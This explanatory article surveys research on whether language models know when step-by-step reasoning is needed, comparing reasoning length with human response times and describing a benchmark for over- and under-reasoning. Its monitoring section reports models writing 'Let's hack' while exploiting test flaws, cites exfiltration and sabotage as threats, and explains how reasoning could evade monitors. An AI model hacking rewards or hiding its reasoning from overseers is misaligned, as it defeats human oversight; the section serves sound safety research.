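# Whether language models know when step-by-step reasoning is needed, and what that means for reading their reasoning

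## What step-by-step reasoning is and when a question needs it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it can reply with the answer alone (a direct answer) or write out intermediate steps first. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought (CoT); a plainer name is written reasoning.

Writing out the steps can change a model's answer from wrong to right. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Martha invites two families of six and three families of four to a party. Eight people are ill, and a quarter of that number have other plans. When a model answered directly, it said 25 guests would come. When it wrote out the steps (24 invited, 10 not coming), it got the correct answer, 14. Other questions don't need steps. When asked whether a Nike shoebox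 would be too small to fit a swan, a model answered yes directly, which saved 284 tokens (the word-sized pieces of text that models read and write).

Newer models partly determine how much reasoning they write. Whether that amount matches what a question needs matters for cost, and also because people read the reasoning as evidence of how the model reached a decision. Unneeded steps may present an answer the model has already settled on as if it were still open. A model that needs few written steps can also reach a decision without leaving a record.

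### Why writing adds computation

A model produces each token with a forward pass, which takes the whole text so far through a stack of layers once, from bottom to top. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, every position in the text first gathers information from earlier positions, and then the layer transforms what each position holds. The top of the stack gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

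A language model has the same number of layers however hard the question is. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but an operation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent operations the model can do in sequence before it produces a token. Writing gets around this limit because each token the model produces becomes input to the next pass, which can build on it.

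Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved formal versions of this intuition in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision answers directly, it can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those solvable by logic circuits of fixed depth and a size polynomial in the length of the input. If it writes $T$ intermediate tokens first, it can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve, provided its internal vectors grow slightly with the length of the input. Roughly, the number of layers limits how many serial steps the transformer can take in a direct answer, and writing $T$ tokens first raises that limit to $T$.

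The same team trained small transformers on four tasks to test the theory. Modular addition (adding up a list and keeping only the remainder) looks serial but has a parallel shortcut, and shallow networks can do it without written steps. Nobody knows such a shortcut for composing a long series of permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, or evaluating a logic circuit. On those three tasks, networks without written steps needed great depth or failed, while fairly shallow ones succeeded when they could write out steps.

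*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of reasoning steps adds hardly any power if its length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input's length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between ten steps and a thousand.

These results concern what a network could compute, with some setting of its weights, as inputs get longer. They don't show which everyday questions a particular trained model lacks the depth to answer in one pass, and it may be able to answer many that people would solve in several steps. To find out which questions need step-by-step reasoning, researchers have to run the model with and without it.

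### Thinking modes and effort settings

At first, people got language models to write out their reasoning by asking for it, with a phrase such as "think step by step". Reasoning models, which became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, write out long reasoning without being asked. Their developers train them to do this, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct final answers.

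Many of these models have a switch between a thinking and a non-thinking mode. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in models such as Alibaba's Qwen3. Both modes use the same weights. With thinking on, the model fills a marked block with reasoning before it answers. With thinking off, the prompt template supplies the block already closed and empty, so the model goes straight to the answer. This makes it easy for researchers to compare two versions of one model that differ only in whether they write out reasoning first.

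Other models have an effort setting. GPT-OSS, a family of OpenAI models with downloadable weights, takes an instruction in the prompt for low, medium or high effort. Neither kind of control fixes the exact length of the reasoning, which runs until the model writes the marker that ends it. On the seven datasets that Lewis-Lim and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,269 tokens on average and the larger Qwen3-32B wrote 884.

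### Need as a comparison

How hard a question looks is a poor test of whether it needs reasoning, because the same question can be hard for one model and trivial for another. The usable test is a comparison: would this model have answered correctly without the steps? If the model gets the answer with them and could not have got it without them, the reasoning was necessary. Over-reasoning means writing reasoning that the answer did not need, and under-reasoning means writing less than a correct answer needed. (Papers often call these overthinking and underthinking.)

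Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, once directly and once with step-by-step reasoning. It gets 62 right both times, 18 right only with reasoning, 8 right only without it, and 12 wrong both times. It would score 62 + 8 = 70 by always answering directly and 62 + 18 = 80 by always reasoning. The 10-point difference doesn't show that reasoning gained 18 correct answers and lost 8.

A perfect chooser would reason only on the 18 questions where reasoning corrects a wrong answer, and would score 88. A chooser that can tell only whether its direct answer is wrong would reason on 30 questions, the 18 that reasoning fixes and the 12 that it doesn't, and would also score 88. It would reason on two-thirds more questions for the same score. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a chooser knows that more steps would fix an answer or only that the answer is wrong.

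A model that always reasons step by step over-reasons on at least 70 of the 100 questions, and one that never does under-reasons on 18. The 12 failures are hard to classify. The steps seem wasted because they didn't help, but a longer attempt might have succeeded, in which case the model reasoned too little.

Real models produce similar splits. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B scored 67.8% when it answered directly and 83.8% when it always reasoned. They also calculated that an oracle, an idealised chooser that reasons exactly when the direct answer is wrong, would score 87.9% while reasoning on 32.2% of questions. The sizes of all four groups can be calculated from these totals. Wang and colleagues counted the groups directly for Qwen3 models of several sizes on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge quiz questions.

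| Model and questions | Source | Right either way (%) | Only with reasoning (%) | Only without (%) | Wrong either way (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | – | 62 | 18 | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-32B, seven datasets | Derived from Lewis-Lim and colleagues | 63.7 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | Wang and colleagues | 19.3 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Wang and colleagues | 44.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 36.1 |
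| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA | Wang and colleagues | 54.9 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 28.6 |

The "only without" column may be surprising. On TriviaQA, thinking turned more than a fifth of the smallest model's correct direct answers into wrong ones, and about a tenth of the 32B model's. Wang and colleagues read the reasoning in these cases and often found phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Their explanation is that reasoning can derive an answer from premises, but it can't supply a fact that the model only half remembers. Further reasoning can bring up a wrong name that seems to fit.

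Some of both middle columns is probably luck. Models usually pick tokens with a degree of randomness, so a question can come out right on one run and wrong on the next with the mode unchanged. A sturdier definition averages over many runs. Wang and colleagues define the residual value of thinking on a question $x$ as

$$\Delta(x) = \mu_T(x) - \mu_N(x),$$

where $\mu_T$ is the model's expected score on that question with thinking and $\mu_N$ its expected score without. A large positive value means the question needs reasoning, a value near zero means the steps make no difference to the score, and a negative value means they do harm. On this definition need comes in degrees, and a single pair of runs gives only a rough reading of it.

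### Which kinds of question gain

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the standard reference on when step-by-step reasoning helps, predates reasoning models. It reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared prompted reasoning with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Reasoning improved results by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding a path through a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, accuracy was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

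Their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, gave similar results. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems like the one about Martha's party, but hardly at all on questions of common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

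To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. A model first turned a word problem into a plan, written as a short Python program. In one condition the model then stated the answer directly, in another it worked through the plan in writing, and in a third a Python interpreter ran the program. On many datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing rather than from the plan alone, and the interpreter usually did better still. This is roughly what we would expect from the theory of serial computation, because each step in executing a plan depends on the one before it.

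Newer experiments find the same broad pattern, but with less clear boundaries. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) has models search long inputs, a task few people would call mathematics. Thinking raised a Qwen model's accuracy at finding the record in a given position from 13% to 98%, and at counting the items in a category from 32% to 96%. A Gemma model from Google gained less, going from 26% to 78% on the first task and from 30% to 62% on the second. Keeping a count over a long list is serial work even when it involves no equations, so "maths and logic" probably always stood for a broader category.

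Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help with handling symbols either. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters in a text, again comparing the same model with thinking on and off. Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt contained one worked example. Gemma4-31B performed practically the same in both modes on four tasks that it already did almost perfectly.

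There is also some evidence that reasoning models do worse on questions about people and everyday conversation. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers tests of inferring what others believe or want. Reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts on one benchmark, but did worse in every pairing on another and in most pairings on a third. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports weaker performance where everyday inference departs from formal logic. For example, people who hear that some guests left usually conclude that others stayed, though this doesn't logically follow. However, both papers compare models that had different training, so the training could explain the results instead of the written steps. The comparisons are more useful for choosing a model than for judging whether a given answer needed its reasoning.

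### Three meanings of "knowing"

The claim that a model knows when to reason could mean that it writes steps where they change the outcome and skips them elsewhere. The 2024 results suggest that a model could do this fairly well with the crude rule of writing steps whenever a question looks mathematical, without any information about its own chances of answering a given question correctly.

The claim could also be about activations, the numbers a model computes inside its layers. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activations whether a direct answer will be right. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain that information. The model may still not use it, and could write a thousand tokens of reasoning about a question that its activations accurately mark as easy.

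The claim could also mean that the model can report when it needs step-by-step reasoning. If asked how sure it is, or whether it needs to work the problem out, it gives answers that match how it then performs. Researchers have tried such reports, among other confidence measures, as a trigger for reasoning. These reports, too, can fail to match behaviour, since a model may rate its answer as nearly certain and then deliberate at length anyway. Evidence that a model knows in one of these ways therefore reveals little about whether it knows in the other two.

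### Written reasoning as evidence

Beyond their effect on accuracy, the steps matter to safety researchers because a monitor, which may be a person or a second model, can read them to learn what a model is doing and why. The main statement of this case is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers at AI companies, universities, non-profits and the UK government. It gives two reasons why such monitoring might work, one much stronger than the other.

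One is necessity, meaning that some tasks require a model to write out its reasoning. The most serious things an AI system might do, such as sabotaging a project or secretly copying itself off its developer's computers, probably require long planning, which requires working memory. In a transformer, results from the upper layers can return to the lower layers only through written tokens, so a long enough chain of dependent thoughts must pass through the text. Models learn from human writing and so tend to use words in their ordinary senses, which lets people follow the reasoning.

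Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that each step in that argument could fail. Some dangerous acts may take little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. The architecture guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, so the harmless part could be visible while the harmful part stays in the activations. Heavier reinforcement learning might make the text less like readable English. New designs that reason in internal vectors instead of words might not need the text at all.

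The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often think in text even when they don't have to. Models caught exploiting a flaw in a test have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Training may partly explain this. When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, nothing directly pushes the reasoning to look good, so it can contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its replies. But a penalty on length might remove this habit, and so might a model's awareness that somebody is reading. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

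This uncertainty matters because the argument from necessity applies to only 18 of the 100 questions. The model gets 62 right with or without reasoning, and a reader who takes its reasoning on those as an account of how it reached the answer is relying on habit. Even for the 18, the assurance is partial, because reasoning can be necessary to different degrees, and reasoning that a model needed can still leave out something that mattered.

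Faithfulness and monitorability are two standards for judging the text, and they are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from what the monitor can see. That can include actions, outputs and other available evidence as well as the reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026).

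Suppose a model decides to cheat before it writes anything, then writes "Let's hack" followed by a page weighing the pros and cons. The page is an unfaithful account of how the model made the choice, but a monitor looking for cheating would still catch the cheating. Reasoning can also be faithful but impossible to monitor, if the model writes down every step it took in a shorthand that no monitor can read.

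Researchers often test faithfulness by altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Korbak and colleagues regard such tests as only a proxy for monitorability, because the tests don't separate the necessity of written reasoning from the propensity to produce it, and they typically use simple question answering. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as a more concrete target than faithfulness and measures two aspects of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning the answer requires).

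Reasoning text that the answer did not need may still be useful to a monitor, though a user who pays by the token would call some of it over-reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that a developer could replace a model at low effort with a smaller model at higher effort and get better monitorability at the same capability, while using more compute in total.

How often models write out their reasoning from necessity rather than habit is also changing. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text, and some changes of architecture have the same effect. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitoring depends on across the UK institute's tests of unreleased models.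 They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. If one generation of models can answer a question only with written reasoning, the next may answer it correctly with or without it, and the argument from necessity would no longer apply to that question.

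## Reasoning length compared with human response times

Psychologists often use response time as a rough measure of how much work a problem requires. If a reasoning model writes more on the problems that take people longer, the length of its reasoning must depend on something in the problem. Experiments that make this comparison provide the best evidence that models adjust how much they write.

### The original experiment

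Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and three colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, November 2025). According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they measured people's effort by timing responses to the millisecond. They measured the models' effort by counting reasoning tokens, because a model's running time depends more on its hardware than on the problem.

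Two of the seven tasks were arithmetic, one with problems written in digits and the other in words. Four others covered syllogisms, formal logic, relations (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, is A taller than C?) and intuitive judgments about what caused an event. The last used grid puzzles from the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid.

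The main model was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with downloadable weights. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the two central correlations between the model's reasoning length and people's response times. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across tasks, with one average per task. (A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.) Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and the grid puzzles took the most.

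The higher figure is less informative because it comes from only seven points, and a model could match it by writing a lot for every coloured grid and little for every sum, however hard the sum. To match the within-task figure, a model has to adjust its reasoning length to the difficulty of individual problems within a task. At that correlation of 0.57, reasoning length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Correlations for individual tasks ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, according to Davidson (2026) in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, while Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, cites 0.27 for relational reasoning.

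### The dispute in PNAS

Three letters challenged the finding in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each.

Ivan Vankov and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at different effort settings. Hu and Wang report that accuracy hardly changed between settings on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote lengthy reasoning even for "2 + 2 = ?". Vankov's team concluded that reasoning length may come from a learned template for wordiness rather than from the particular problem. De Varda's team replied that length rises with the features that make a problem complex, and that a trivial sum is near the bottom of the scale.

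This reply addresses the criticism that reasoning length ignores difficulty, but not the criticism that models reason more than they need to. A model can write more for 47 + 38 than for 2 + 2 and still write more than either sum needs. The accuracy result is also weaker than it looks. When Hu and Wang varied the same setting on similar tasks, reasoning length changed little, so there was no strong reason to expect accuracy to change. Accuracy on arithmetic also had almost no room to improve. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the original data and left arithmetic out because all the reasoning models were already at the top of the scale.

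Yueqing Hu objected that the written text may help the model produce the words that come next without representing what it computes. There is some independent evidence that the length of reasoning does not always match the difficulty of the problem. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) describes transformers trained from scratch to reproduce the steps of A*, a standard method for finding a shortest path. The number of steps they wrote was only loosely correlated with the problem's complexity. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes replacing length as a measure of effort with the share of tokens whose prediction keeps changing in the model's deeper layers before it settles.

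De Varda's team replied that reasoning need not be faithful for its length to predict how long people take to solve a problem. De Varda had already told MIT News that the text often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, so the actual computation probably takes place in a non-verbal form. The reply defends the correlation without claiming anything about the content of the reasoning. That's a reasonable position for a psychologist, but a monitor reads the content, and even a perfect match between length and difficulty wouldn't show that the words record how the model reached its answer.

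Marin Dujmović argued that similar behaviour doesn't imply similar mechanisms, comparing people and models to a bird and a car. De Varda's team replied that they were describing an empirical match between reasoning length and human response times, one worth explaining, and were not claiming that models and people use the same algorithm. Dujmović's objection matters more for psychology than for whether models know when to reason, since a model could reason longer on problems that need it by a method completely unlike a person's.

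### Changing the effort setting

Yueqing Hu later tested the match further with Tianhong Wang by varying the models' reasoning effort. They reasoned that a match reflecting the structure of the problems should survive this change, while one caused by wordiness might not. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the grid puzzles because those may depend more on vision than on verbal reasoning.

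Reasoning length tracked human response times about equally well at all three effort settings. Within tasks, every correlation was positive, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91. Their average, on the transformed scale that Hu and Wang used to compare settings, was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. The correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at each setting.

A small difference between averages doesn't prove that there is no effect, so they also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The three comparisons gave values between 0.41 and 0.43, meaning the data were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting made no difference as if it made one. These results are inconclusive, because by convention a Bayes factor must be below one-third to count as even moderate evidence for no difference. Each comparison had only 12 pairs of values, one for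 each model on each task.

Hu and Wang then tested whether reasoning length also changes with smaller differences in difficulty within arithmetic. They compared subtraction with addition, problems that need a carry with problems that don't, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers. Two formats, two models and three settings gave 48 comparisons. In 47 of them, the models wrote more on the version that people find harder, and the other was a virtual tie.

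The 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons made three times, because the effort setting barely affected the length of the arithmetic reasoning. Some of them also have a simple explanation, since a problem with more numbers or more digits is longer, and a model that restates it will write more. Carries are a better test, because 27 + 15 and 22 + 15 are the same length but only the first needs a carry. People took reliably longer over carries when the problems were in digits, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more for carries in digits at all three effort settings, but the smaller model didn't. General wordiness wouldn't easily produce that pattern.

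The effort setting had little effect on how long the model reasoned. On arithmetic, its reasoning was about the same length at high effort as at low effort (a ratio of about 1.0). The differences were larger on logic and relational reasoning, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang interpret the setting as a limit on how much the model may write. On this view, reinforcement learning has already fixed how the model divides its tokens among problems, so raising the limit changes nothing on easy problems, where the model never reaches it. They compare the model to a skilled person who, given more time, does much the same thing.

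This interpretation fits the data, but so does a simpler one, that the effort setting mostly failed to change the reasoning length. Hu and Wang say in their methods that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting didn't change the length, which was the case for arithmetic at least. GPT-OSS receives the setting as an instruction in its prompt, so any ceiling would be one the model had learned to stay under. A sharper test would check whether low effort shortens only the longest reasoning. The experiment also covers only two models, both from one family.

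### What distillation does to the match

If training determines how a model allocates its reasoning, a different kind of training should change that allocation. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng et al., 2026) tested this with distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate text written by a larger "teacher". The paper compared the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, with six students and with comparable versions of the students' underlying models that had not learned from R1's reasoning.

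On the same six tasks, the correlation between reasoning length and human response times averaged 0.64 for the teacher and 0.34 for the students. It averaged 0.53 for the comparison models, which had never seen the teacher's reasoning and were only told to think step by step. The students had a lower correlation than the comparison models but were more accurate, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%. A model can get better at solving problems while its reasoning length becomes a worse guide to which ones people find hard.

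Hu and colleagues explain the drop by saying that students inflate their reasoning by a fixed factor, about 2.44, whatever the difficulty. This can't be the whole explanation. They calculated the correlations on the logarithm of reasoning length, and if a model multiplies every length $C$ by a constant $k$, then

$$\log(kC) = \log k + \log C.$$

If every value shifts by the same amount, the correlation stays the same. For the correlation to fall, the students must also have changed which problems got more reasoning relative to the others. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the students' pattern of effort across problems resembled the teacher's only weakly (a correlation of 0.32), which supports this explanation.

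The team concludes that a human-like allocation of effort emerges from reinforcement learning and that imitation loses it. The first claim is less well supported than the second, because DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training, reached 0.56, not far below R1's 0.64. Much of the match with human response times may need no special training, because a model that writes out every step will write more when a problem has more steps, without estimating how hard the problem is.

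Other tasks give mixed evidence. On the grid puzzles, Han-yu Wang found correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, so the reasoning models do seem to have something V3 lacks on that task. In Arthur's experiment, R1 scored higher than V3, but the difference was not reliable.

### Judgments, explanations and invented words

Mathematics and logic problems often show on their surface how much work they need. Later experiments used tasks where this is less true.

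Davidson studied content moderation, where there is no correct answer to check. Each of 1,854 people judged 15 pairs of invented social media posts, choosing the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson set the difficulty in advance by varying the slurs. The choice is easy if one post contains a much worse slur than the other, but if both contain the same slur, the person or model has to weigh other things. People took 31% longer over pairs with the same slur, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more. The posts shared a format and were similar in length, so longer inputs can't easily explain the result.

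How strong the correlation looks depends heavily on how much averaging goes into it, as Davidson's own figures show.

| Grouping of the decisions | Number of groups | Correlation, six models | Highest possible given noise in human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single decisions) | – | 0.15–0.19 | – |
| By slurs, topics and users' identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| By slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
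| By slurs alone | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

Averaging removes the noise in individual response times, which also depend on things like reading speed and attention. It doesn't create the pattern, since random groups of the same sizes gave correlations no higher than those for single decisions. But for someone looking at one piece of reasoning, the relevant correlation is the one for single decisions, in the first row. They can infer a lot from its length about which kinds of case people find hard, but little about how long a particular person would take over a particular case.

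Arthur tested abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for some facts. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The choices are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the second is correct. There were 160 such items and 120 participants. Longer items took people longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of item length from both reasoning length and response time. The remaining correlation between the two ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models and was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3.

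A single run of a model is also a noisy measure of its reasoning length. When Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times per item, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and averaged the lengths, the correlation with human response times rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Some of the weaker correlations elsewhere may therefore understate how well a model's typical reasoning length follows how difficult people find the items.

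In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that models reason longer on questions that people take longer to answer. They used invented words that look Italian. In one experiment, people saw a real word such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism) and chose which of two invented words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, seemed closer to it in meaning. In the other, they matched an invented word to one of two real ones. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning length had no reliable correlation with response times in any of four tests (two experiments, each with two prompts). OpenAI's o4-mini showed a reliable correlation in one of its four tests, at 0.28. If there were no real correlation, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one such result.

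Each experiment had only 50 items, so a true correlation of 0.2 would usually have gone undetected. Still, the match between reasoning length and human response times plausibly doesn't extend to these items. The models' choices in the first experiment mostly agreed with people's no more often than chance, which suggests that the models weren't responding to the cues that make these items easy or hard for an Italian speaker. Chen and colleagues suggest that the way models split text into tokens may hide those cues. If a problem is hard for people for reasons that don't affect the model, there is no reason to expect the model to write more on it.

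### Long reasoning that fails

These correlations compare different problems, so they don't show what happens when a person or a model gets stuck on a given problem. On the grid puzzles, Han-yu Wang found that the models' failed attempts were about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones, while people's failed attempts were about 8% shorter. Some of this is because harder puzzles produce both more reasoning and more failures. But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, models still wrote more when they failed, while people still spent longer when they succeeded.

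People seem to give up on some puzzles quickly and persist where they are making progress. The models' failed attempts contained more phrases like "wait" and "hmm", even after Wang adjusted for length. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between models that solved a puzzle and models that didn't, not between good and bad runs of the same model. The pattern was similar for intuitive judgments but less clear for relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight errors.

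Readers may find unusually long reasoning more useful as a warning than as a sign of care. Davidson's results also support this. Depending on the model, it made the same choice as the human participant 75–95% of the time on the 20% of pairs where it wrote least, but 51–63% of the time on the 20% where it wrote most. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Davidson suggests using length to select cases for human review.

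### Adjustment without economy

Reasoning length can correlate positively with human response times overall and still be poorly matched to difficulty on many individual problems. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a study in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result, although it was less accurate on the two-step task.

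The larger limitation is that a correlation doesn't show whether a model reasons too much or too little overall. Suppose three questions need 10, 50 and 200 tokens of reasoning, and a model writes 200, 1,000 and 4,000. Its reasoning length correlates perfectly with need, but 95% of what it writes is unnecessary. A model that wrote half of what each question needed would get the same perfect correlation. Human response times can't distinguish these cases, because nobody knows how many tokens of reasoning correspond to one second of human thought.

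## A benchmark for too much and too little reasoning

To find out whether a model reasons too much overall, researchers must first check which test questions need reasoning. The work that led to such a test goes back to December 2024, when Chen, Xu and colleagues reported in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that early reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models to reach the same answer to 2 plus 3.

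One response from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview was 901 tokens long and reached the answer 13 times. The first solution took 39 tokens. After that, the model split the addition into smaller steps, counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, set up an equation, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic or a programming language might change the result. Six of the 13 solutions repeated a method the model had already used.

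The pattern held on three sets of maths problems, from elementary school to competition level. In more than 92% of responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. Both models tested also gave more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of a competition set and 3.0 on the two hardest, although its responses grew longer with difficulty. Length can therefore rise with difficulty, as it did in the comparisons with human response times, while repetition falls.

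The 92% figure shows that the later solutions rarely changed anything. It doesn't show that these problems needed no reasoning, because the first solution also contains worked steps (287 tokens on average for QwQ on the easiest set). Some checking is sensible because a model has no answer key, but twelve more solutions to 2 + 3 are too many.

### How OptimalThinkingBench works

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines a set of easy questions with a set of hard tasks and gives each model a single score for both. A test that only penalised long reasoning would favour a model that never reasoned.

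Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, a model without a thinking mode, wrote most of the easy questions. They cover 72 subjects, and a typical one asks for the length in centimetres of a steel rod 1 metre long. The same model then answered each question eight times, and the team kept the question only if all eight answers matched the original answer. This left 1,327 questions, and the team added 133 easy competition maths problems.

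The filter removes ambiguous and difficult questions, but it would miss a mistake that Llama-4-Maverick makes consistently, because that model wrote the questions, answered them and judged the answers. One question asks which layer of the atmosphere protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. A reasoning model went back and forth over whether the ozone layer is a layer or only part of one, answered "stratosphere", and was marked wrong. The paper presents this as overthinking, though the question is also loosely worded.

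The filter also shows only that Llama-4-Maverick can answer the general questions without a thinking mode. Some of these questions did need reasoning for the smallest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy on them rose by 3.7 points with thinking. Thinking changed the larger Qwen3 models' accuracy by less than one point.

For the hard half, the team started with 100 types of puzzle and four maths benchmarks. They kept a task only if Qwen3-1.7B with thinking beat Qwen3-235B without thinking, even though the larger model has over 100 times as many parameters. The main text gives the required lead as more than 10 percentage points, but the appendix gives it as more than 30. Eleven puzzle types and two maths competitions passed. The puzzles include mazes, Go problems, letter counting and simplifying fractions. Programs check the puzzle answers, so no model has to judge them.

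This is a strict test of need, because it rules out tasks where a bigger model can make up for the missing reasoning. The poor results of models without thinking therefore partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. The hard half can show how much worse a model does when it reasons too little on such tasks, but not how common those tasks are.

### The score

On the easy half, let $c_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $k_i$ be the number of thinking tokens it writes. The share of the $n$ questions it answers correctly with fewer than $t$ tokens is

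$$\text{OAA}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[k_i < t],$$

and the easy score averages this over all limits up to 1,000 tokens:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{1000}\int_0^{1000} \text{OAA}_t \, dt.$$

In effect, a correct answer that uses $k_i$ thinking tokens earns $1 - k_i/1000$ points, or zero if $k_i$ is 1,000 or more. Suppose a model gets three of four questions right, using 0, 200 and 1,500 thinking tokens, and gets the fourth wrong. It earns 1 + 0.8 + 0 + 0 = 1.8 points out of 4, so its easy score is 45% although its accuracy is 75%.

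The combined score is the harmonic mean of the easy score and the accuracy on the hard half, which stays close to the lower of the two. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.3 and 57.9, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 83.3 \times 57.9}{83.3 + 57.9} \approx 68.3.$$

### Results by type of model

Aggarwal and colleagues tested 33 models, counting the two modes of a hybrid model separately. None did very well on both halves.

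| Model | Thinking | Easy: accuracy (%) | Easy: thinking tokens | Easy score | Hard: accuracy (%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Off | 96.9 | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | On | 98.3 | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 97.4 | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 99.3 | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | On | 97.1 | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
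| o3 | On | 97.5 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |

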